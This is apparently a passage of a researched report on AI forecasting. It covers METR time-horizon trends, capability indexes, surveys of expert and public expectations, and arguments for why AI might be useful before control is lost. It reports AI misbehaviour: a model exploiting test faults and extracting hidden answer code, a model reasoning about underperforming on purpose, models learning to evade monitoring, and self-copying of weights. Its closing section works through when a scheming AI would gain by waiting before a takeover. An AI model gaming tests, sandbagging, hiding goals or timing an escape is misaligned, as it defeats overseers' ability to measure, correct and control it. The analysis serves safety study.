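Growth since 2019 has been faster than exponential overall, because the doubling time has fallen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. But it may have stopped falling. In January 2026, METR calculated the doubling time since 2024 as 109 days with its old tasks, close to the November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days), and 89 days with its new ones. This looks more like one exponential trend followed by a faster one than a doubling time that keeps falling, although the change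 of tasks makes it hard to be sure.

### Where the trend would lead

If the trend continues from 27 hours, the time to reach a longer target is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. A work-month of 167 hours is about 6.2 times 27 hours, so reaching it takes log₂(6.2) ≈ 2.6 doublings. A work-year of 2,000 hours is about 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings.

| Time horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes seven months |
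|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About 9 months (August 2027) | About 18 months (May 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | About 22 months (September 2028) | About 43 months (June 2030) |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the same trend and projected that AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month of work between late 2028 and early 2031. Models have since improved so much that they would reach that level sooner than projected even if the doubling time returned to seven months.

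An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the rate. If the true figure today is 13.5 hours, every date in the table moves back by one doubling, which is 3.6 or seven months depending on the doubling time used. Choosing the wrong doubling time can shift the work-year date by almost two years.

LEAP's forecast that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030 now looks even more out of date than it did in May. If 80% time horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the best public models already have an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours, though on different tasks from the ones the panel had in mind.

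The dates in the table extend a trend on software and research tasks that one worker can do alone from written instructions, so they are not forecasts of general intelligence. Most projects that take people months require working with others. METR's author says there is no right answer to what a three-year time horizon would mean, because no task in the set involves going back and forth with a person. Time horizons also vary widely by type of work. By late 2025, those for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. That is a lag of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about 19 to 24 months if time horizons for such skills double every 3.6 months, which nobody has shown. The same author put one model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

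Even for software, the 27-hour figure depends on whom METR times. When Kwa and colleagues tested some fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Most of the people METR times are like the contractors, skilled but new to the problem. By those ratios, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours could take someone who knows the code well only 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

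### How exact the numbers are

METR's time horizon estimates have wide error bars. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or about 3 to 12 hours. A METR author, discussing an earlier estimate for the same model, said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

A shortage of long tasks is a large part of the problem. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, nobody can tell how long a task must be for the model to fail half the time. The November set contains much longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive.

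METR replies that the growth rate matters more than any one model's time horizon and is much easier to measure. Task lengths in the set span a factor of about 10,000, and an error that doubles every time horizon moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that few people had tried and uncertain estimates of task length. Counting failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

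The reply works less well for errors that affect only long tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham points out that if the estimated lengths are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. If METR has been overestimating long tasks by a factor of two while timing short ones correctly, one of the five doublings since March 2025 would not be real, and the doubling time over that period would be five months instead of four. ErnestScribbler found a similar gap. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this can't be tested with the public data.

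The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate. Switching to the January set shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models did worse on the new tasks and newer models did better. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

Cheating is a newer problem. In METR's 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

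### Work that is hard to check

AI companies now train models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. This works best when a program can score the attempts. METR's tasks also need automatic scoring, so the companies are training models on the kind of work that METR tests. METR's author acknowledges that any task a program can grade can become training material. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, a test therefore has to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

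Epoch AI found the same pattern when it looked for acceleration across several measures. The three on which progress had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Another test, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models take it without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

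Kwa and colleagues tested whether realistic work follows a slower trend. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is some of the best evidence that the trend extends beyond neat puzzles, though it covers only tasks that a program could score.

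METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI has similarly reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

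The models are improving at this work too. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But a doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal ratings, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. AI performance on judgement-heavy work could be following the same exponential trend a year or two behind, or improving much more slowly.

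### An index that rises in a straight line

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of that trend. Apart from such jumps, the index has risen roughly in a straight line, which seems to contradict METR's exponential trend.

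A straight line on a constructed scale means little, because rescaling the scores can change the shape of the curve. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 150, so progress looks linear. Replacing each score s with 2^(s/10) gives 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768. The models and their order are the same, but progress now looks exponential. Similarly, METR's time horizon grows exponentially, but its logarithm rises in a straight line.

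Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way Celsius does, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. If he is right, no one can check the claim that AI capability is growing exponentially, though a claim about one particular measure can still be right or wrong.

Hours of human work are a real unit, but multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this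 easier range between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about an hour, so their progress in those years may look faster than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

Sudden bends in a trend are more informative than its overall shape, because a smooth change of scale can't create or remove them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that the index's slope was about constant until mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. The slope then roughly doubled and stayed about constant. Anthropic's models show a similar bend about a year later. nostalgebraist suspects that each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically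 accelerating AI research right now* that METR's researchers instead think most of Anthropic's continuing speed comes from AI speeding up AI research.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

A third measure is the loss developers track during pretraining, an earlier stage of development in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the right piece a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

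In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The usual scaling laws, under which each further improvement takes more computing power than the last, would have predicted a slowdown.

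Loss has no doubling time, so these numbers can't confirm an exponential. They suggest that progress sped up in 2026, but the bend has other possible explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If so, the steep part of the record is mostly delayed progress, and it should level off once OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but grants that it is possible, since the sample of code was small.

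Loss also leaves out much of what makes recent models useful. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

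The opposite happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but the broad capability indexes did not. On December 5, METR tentatively suggested that this happened because models differ in how well they use a long output, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas many benchmarks let a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A new model could therefore be much better at single predictions without improving as much on long problems.

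### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

Nothing physical doubles forever. Many things that seem to grow exponentially, such as bacteria in a dish, follow an S-curve, in which growth slows as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, the growth rate is r × (1 − H/K), where r is the early rate, H is the current level and K is the ceiling. When H is far below K, 1 − H/K is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential.

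METR's data can't rule out a ceiling quite close to today's level. If the ceiling were 270 hours, about a month and a half of work, models with a time horizon of 27 hours would be a tenth of the way there. The doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 4.0, and with error bars of a factor of two, METR would have little chance of detecting the slowdown.

But a critic could have made the same argument at any earlier point. In March 2025 the data were equally compatible with a ceiling of ten hours, and models have since passed it. The S-curve objection is useful only if there is a reason to expect a slowdown at a particular level or date.

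*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of AI companies' spending on computing. This is plausible, because a company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold within its existing budget, while one that already uses 50% can only double it without a bigger budget.

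The predicted slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, the pace the post described. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, which could hide a modest change, and the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining may have made up for smaller gains elsewhere. The prediction also covers 2027, so it could still come true.

Growth could also speed up again. METR's author thinks there is a good argument that it eventually will, because an AI that could do everything people do would have no upper limit on task length, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, any number of doublings would fit within 36 months. AI would then reach work-year tasks in about 17 months, instead of 22 at a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% longer,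 it would take about 29 months. There is little data on which is closer to the truth, yet in the AI Futures Project's model, changing this assumption alone can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

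## Who expects benefits first and trouble later?

Some prominent technologists expect AI to be useful first and dangerous later, and Bill Gates said so publicly in 2015. It is hard to tell how many people agree with them, because the large surveys measure whether people expect AI to turn out well or badly overall, not whether they expect the benefits to come before the harms.

### Gates, Altman, Hinton and Stiennon

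In January 2015 a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" (Griffin, 2015, *Artificial intelligence will become strong and threaten us, says Bill Gates*). He expected machines to do a lot of jobs at first without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", and to become intelligent enough to be a concern "a few decades after that".

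Those decades start when machines do a lot of jobs, not in 2015. If machines reached that point in 2027, the worrying period would begin around 2050 or later. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts put only about a year between AI that can replace the best AI researchers and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work. So someone can agree with Gates that benefits would come before trouble and still think he was badly wrong about the timing.

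In the same session, which Cosmos' *Bill Gates concerned about artificial intelligence* also covers, Gates expected computer vision, speech recognition and translation to be very good within ten years. He also thought robots would master jobs such as picking fruit and moving hospital patients. The software arrived roughly on time, but AI is still much better at desk work than at physical work, so some of the early benefits he expected have not arrived.

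A year later Gates described a different danger. In *Bill Gates on Reddit*, Hutt quotes him as worrying about what happens "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence". Even if such an AI obeyed its owners perfectly, everyone else would still be in trouble.

In 2015, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, was running the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. He told an Airbnb conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, thinks he was at least partly joking. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives a slightly longer version of the quote, in which AI will "sort of" end the world, and argues that he was not making a forecast.

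Altman's worry seems to have been sincere. According to *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015), he said in the same interview that he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety if he were president. He also wrote a two-part essay that year, reposted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, whose first part explains why people should be afraid of machine intelligence. Great companies are a narrower benefit than the one Gates described, because they make founders and investors rich but other people may not gain much.

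Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In an interview that CBS (2025) aired on April 26, he compared people to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports that he also expects AI to transform education and medicine, and perhaps to solve climate change. He put the risk that AI eventually takes control at 10–20%, which he called a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. That August, another article in Fortune (2025) gave the same range for a worse outcome, AI wiping humans out.

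Hinton's estimate implies an 80–90% chance that AI never takes control, although he is often cited as predicting disaster. He thinks a good period followed by loss of control is a serious possibility, but not the most likely future.

Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, gives a fuller account than any of them. If everyone stopped improving AI today, he writes, the existing systems would still gradually transform the world over several years, as smartphones did. If the work continues, he thinks AI will most likely outperform every human at most economically and strategically important tasks within ten years. He thinks developers very likely won't have fixed alignment by the time AI is involved in every decision. AIs might then overthrow people suddenly, or people might lose control without noticing and dwindle in number over a generation. He also describes a case in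 which some governments and companies keep control of their own AIs but can't protect their people from everyone else's AIs. He doesn't say how likely each of these three outcomes is.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Many AI researchers expect a good outcome while taking a terrible one seriously. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

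The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. The mean was 9% because some researchers gave much higher numbers. The median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three surveys.

The five probabilities in these answers add up to 100%, so they describe alternative endings rather than a forecast of benefits followed by trouble. A researcher who gives 60% to good outcomes and 5% to extinction thinks either is possible. If AI brought 50 wonderful years and then human extinction, the respondent would presumably count that as extremely bad, and the answer would not show the 50 good years. A 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues summarise, has the same limitation. It found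 that 72% were optimistic about where people would "land with AI in the end".

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

Those 20 years end in 2046, and the median LEAP expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century. For that expert, the question is mostly about the years before AGI, so a positive answer is consistent with benefits coming first but doesn't show whether the expert expects trouble later. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could give the same answer and mean that the 18 years after AGI will go well.

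The panel also expects gains and losses at the same time. About 73% of experts think AI will make people better at solving problems, and 68% think it will make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Fewer superforecasters (51%) expect people to get worse at forming relationships. The public is almost as worried about relationships as the experts (67%) but much less hopeful about problem-solving (49%).

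### What the American public expects

Most Americans don't seem to be looking forward to a good period. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys that used random samples and found more negative views than positive in all of them. In June 2026, 52% of the people Pew surveyed were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

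A few polls specify a time frame. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about the next ten years, and YouGov (2026) asked about the long term. The table compares these polls with LEAP's public sample and a March Quinnipiac University poll whose results Roser includes.

| Poll | When (2026) | Period | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March | None stated | 34% | 55% |
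| Annenberg | June–July | Next 10 years | 18% | 39% |
| LEAP's public sample | April–May | Next 20 years | 42% | |
| YouGov | May | Long term | 25% | 51% |

The exact percentages aren't comparable, partly because Annenberg let people answer that good and bad effects would be equal, and 35% did. LEAP's 42% is more than twice Annenberg's 18%, but the samples and the wording probably explain more of that difference than the time period does. The difference therefore may not mean that people expect AI's second decade to be better than its first. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) also covers the next 20 years, and there too more people expected a negative effect than a positive one.

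Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, comes closest to separating near effects from distant ones. More people expected AI to do harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If the share expecting more good than harm was still 34%, as in March, then at least 7% of Americans (because the two shares add up to 107%) and at most 34% both expected more good than harm and were concerned about survival. That group would include people who expect benefits first and trouble later, but also people who expect both next year.

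None of these results compares the same people's views of near and distant effects, so they can't show how many Americans expect benefits first. A pollster could find out by asking people whether AI will do more good or harm over the next five years, then asking them the same about the period after AI can do most jobs better than people.

### Hardship first and abundance later

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, the company's lab for ambitious projects, expects trouble first and benefits later. The Singju Post (2025) has a transcript of his August 4, 2025 podcast interview, whose title mentions 15 years of hell before heaven. LADbible's *Former Google executive issues bleak warning for next ’15 years of dystopia’* quotes him as expecting "escalating signs" in 2026 and "a clear slip in 2027". He thinks the bad period will last 12 to 15 years, so it would end between 2039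 and 2042.

Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports that Gawdat attributes the hardship to human "stupidity" and expects it to disrupt freedom, human connection and accountability, among other things. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he argued that intelligence is neither good nor bad in itself, but that an arms race is directing it to benefit a few. He expects "total abundance" in the end. He also rejects the idea that AI will create enough new work to replace what it takes, though he said the best people in any job will keep it "for a while", according to Fortune (2025).

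Gawdat's order would look more likely if employment, wages or civil liberties fell broadly in 2027 and 2028 while people still had full control of their AI systems. National employment figures showed little sign of such a fall when Todd reviewed forecasts in October 2026. Fortune named Duolingo, Workday and Klarna as companies that had cut staff or stopped hiring to prepare for AI, but a few companies are weak evidence for a dystopia.

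Even a large fall in wages would not show that Gawdat is right, because workers also lose income and influence in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual loss of control. Gawdat differs in expecting a recovery, which nobody can check until about 2040.

### Gradual benefits with ordinary problems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to bring gradual change rather than a sudden golden age or a takeover. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people and organisations decide whether to use them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a laboratory breakthrough may change little elsewhere for years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations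 to stay in control, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. They expect harms similar to those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

They call this their median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it. They also decline to predict what comes after it, pointing out that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen computers. So their view doesn't rule out serious trouble in the more distant future.

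Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of AI researchers in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The organisation will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and institutions to slow the effects. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody reforms them. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggested that agents can't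 yet do open-ended AI research.

This finding and METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research could both be correct, even though they seem to conflict. AI can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments long before it can produce a good paper alone.

This view gains support when AI improves a great deal and national output, employment and health change only slowly, which is roughly what has happened so far. But the early years would look much the same if benefits came first and loss of control later, so a calm decade would be only weak evidence that control will last. Research by AI agents is a better indicator. If experts keep rejecting this research for several more generations of models, Narayanan and Kapoor's view becomes more likely. If experts begin to accept it and progress speeds up further, the discontinuity that Narayanan allows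 for may have begun.

### Harm already under way

Some critics think debates about future utopias and takeovers are a distraction. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that panic over rogue machines and hype about abundance both misdirect public concern.

Many researchers are concerned about problems that don't require anything like superintelligence. When Grace and colleagues asked them about the next 30 years, 86% considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same about worsening economic inequality.

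Public opinion fits this view too. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that finding from an October poll. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their opinion of it got worse. Perhaps they find it useful but think it is bad for everyone else, or their employers expect them to use it. However, polls measure beliefs about AI, which can differ from its actual effects.

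Anyone who claims that harm came first would have to show that losses from fraud, false information and job cuts already exceed the gains from cheaper services and faster work. That would mean the period before any loss of control was worse than Gates hoped, but control could still be lost later.

### Benefits and dangers together

Benefits and dangers could also grow together, because the same ability often produces both. An AI that finds security flaws in software helps companies fix them and criminals exploit them. Hinton worried about such misuse when he left Google in 2023, so he doesn't think all the danger is in the future.

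Prospect describes Kokotajlo as expecting AI to make people almost unbelievably prosperous and healthy while its goals remain unknowable and dangerous. He also believes that AI systems already lie to their users.

Many members of the public seem to expect both benefits and harm from AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% said it would have valuable ones, so at least 21% must expect both. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57% rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% considered both significant. Neither survey covered when people expected the good and bad effects to arrive.

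The best evidence on whether benefits come before trouble would be the usual delay between the first widespread use of a new AI ability and the first serious harm from it. A delay of many years would support the benefits-first view, while a delay of a few months would mean that benefits and dangers are arriving together. Misuse probably has a short delay, since criminals can often use a new model as soon as everyone else can. Loss of control could take much longer, because it may require AI far more capable than the systems that first become useful.

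## Why might AI be useful for years before control is lost?

AI might be useful for years before people lose control of it, for four reasons. Being useful may take much less ability than overpowering human institutions. An AI with goals of its own may cooperate for as long as resistance would fail. People may hand over their work piece by piece, gaining each time, until they can no longer take it back. Training may work well until the AI's output becomes too hard for people to check. Any of these could produce a good period alone, or several could happen together. They would leave different warning signs, and some would leave very few.

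### Useful before powerful

A company can sell an AI with a single skill if a person is there to catch its mistakes, but taking control away from people would require many skills at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven that could matter: acting on long plans, deceiving people, working out what people believe, recognising its own situation (such as being tested), evading oversight, persuading people, and copying itself to other computers. Experts disagree about which of these an AI would need, but it would probably have to combine several over a long period in the real world.

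Suppose a takeover required all seven to work, one after another, with no second chances. An AI that managed each half the time would succeed less than 1% of the time. At 80% each, it would succeed about 21% of the time, and at 95%, about 70%. An AI could therefore be a valuable product for years while its chance of taking over stayed tiny, but that chance would then rise quickly.

The evidence so far fits this explanation. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* found growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control, but judged that current systems did not yet have the abilities a loss of control would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In one laboratory study, though, a model copied to new servers what researchers had told it were its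 own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The February report also found that agents lose track of long tasks, but this is less reassuring now because time horizons have grown so much since then.

Nobody knows how much ability an AI would need to take over. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would not be easy. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he and his colleagues found it possible but extremely difficult. But people can lose control without going extinct, and that would take less ability. Good security raises the ability an AI would need, while giving it access to power grids or bank accounts lowers it.

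In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety research but cannot overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He thinks people could make good use of this period, and suggests that developers who can slow down for only a limited time do so then. But he admits that the sweet spot might be too brief to use, or might not exist, because an AI capable enough to transform safety research might already be capable enough to take over. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that there will be no distinct moment when AGI arrives and no clear pause in which AI researchers could solve alignment first.

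These objections apply to the largest benefits, not to ordinary ones such as help with programming, which have already arrived. If curing most diseases requires an AI that could also overpower people, there may be no safe period in which to enjoy the cures.

If the good period lasted only because AI systems were too weak to evade oversight, people would see useful systems occasionally try to evade it and fail. A world in which AI stays safe would also have accidents, but few such attempts. Visible failed attempts could give developers years of warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when models try this now, they usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

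### Cooperating until it can win

Developers would get much less warning from an AI that hides its goals. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which automation mostly goes well for years, though now and then a driverless truck crashes or a military drone fires on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves very well, and they release it. Once the system is powerful enough, it turns against people, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn".

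1. An AI ends up with a goal that its developers did not intend.
2. While it is weak, acting on that goal openly would lead the developers to retrain it or shut it down, so it does better by cooperating.
3. As it becomes more capable, it also becomes better at cooperating, and its record improves.
4. Once it is strong enough to win, it has no more reason to cooperate.

How long the AI waits depends on what it would gain or lose by waiting. Suppose an attempt to take control would succeed with probability p now and probability q next year, and developers have a probability r of replacing or correcting the AI in the meantime. The AI does better by waiting when (1 − r) × q is greater than p. If p is 10%, q is 30% and r is 20%, waiting raises its chance of success from 10% to 24%. But if its chances have levelled off at 90% this year and 92% next year, and r is still 20%, waiting lowers its chance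 to about 74%, so it does better by acting now.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a superintelligent AI could delay taking control for decades, since it doesn't age and may lose very little by waiting. In the meantime it could gather resources, win people's trust and become part of energy grids, banking, healthcare and supply chains. By the time it acted, people would depend on it too heavily to resist much. Yampolskiy still considers a sudden takeover plausible, but thinks a delayed one has received too little attention.

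An AI that doesn't age can still be replaced, and AI companies often release new models. With a 20% chance of replacement each year, a model would have only about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. At 1% a year, it would have about a 74% chance of lasting 30. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is already hard to remove, and much weaker for today's models. Bostrom suggests, however, that an AI might not mind replacement if it expected its successor to have a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a way that misleads the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more.

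Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that needs no long-term plot. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, so anyone looking for hidden plans before that point would have found none.

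In both versions, people would see fewer accidents as AI gets smarter, just as they would if AI were going to stay safe. The difference would show mainly when the AI could misbehave without anyone finding out.

The best reason to expect AI to be useful for years before control is lost is that an AI has to learn to hide its goals, and will probably do it badly at first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples that would not fool an attentive person for long. A game-playing AI that had failed to answer another player claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. During a test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test and discussed doing badly on purpose.

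The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason for hope in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training changes a model a little at a time, so the model may learn to do roughly the right thing before it can seek influence in a sophisticated way. But this doesn't fully reassure him. Once a model is sophisticated enough, seeking influence also earns good scores, since doing well in training helps it gain influence. If the model has learned its intended goal imperfectly, training might improve its scores just as easily by making it seek influence as by correcting what it learned.

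Developers can also remove the warning signs without removing their cause. In some experiments, penalising models for evading oversight taught them to evade the monitoring instead. A fall in incidents is good news only if developers can tell whether they removed the cause or just the warning signs.

### Handing over the work

People could also lose control without any AI plotting against them. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a chief executive who adopts AI to keep up with competitors and finds its advice good "over and over again", until the job is mostly clicking "yes, go ahead". Military commanders face even more pressure to adopt AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that refusing to use a faster and cheaper system can look irresponsible when an enemy has one.

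Each of these decisions can be sensible even if together they leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 companies can each gain 10 units by handing their decisions to AI. Each handover also reduces society's influence by 20 units, a loss spread evenly over all 100 companies. A company that hands over its decisions gains 10 units and loses only 0.2 units from its own handover, for a net gain of 9.8. When all 100 do it, each gains 10 and loses 20, so each ends up 10 units worse off.

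Kulveit and colleagues identify several ways such handovers become hard to reverse. People stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, sometimes long before it does. A government could replace lost wages by sharing the wealth AI produces, but its citizens would then depend for income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Governments that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Automated forces might also carry out orders that soldiers and police officers could refuse.

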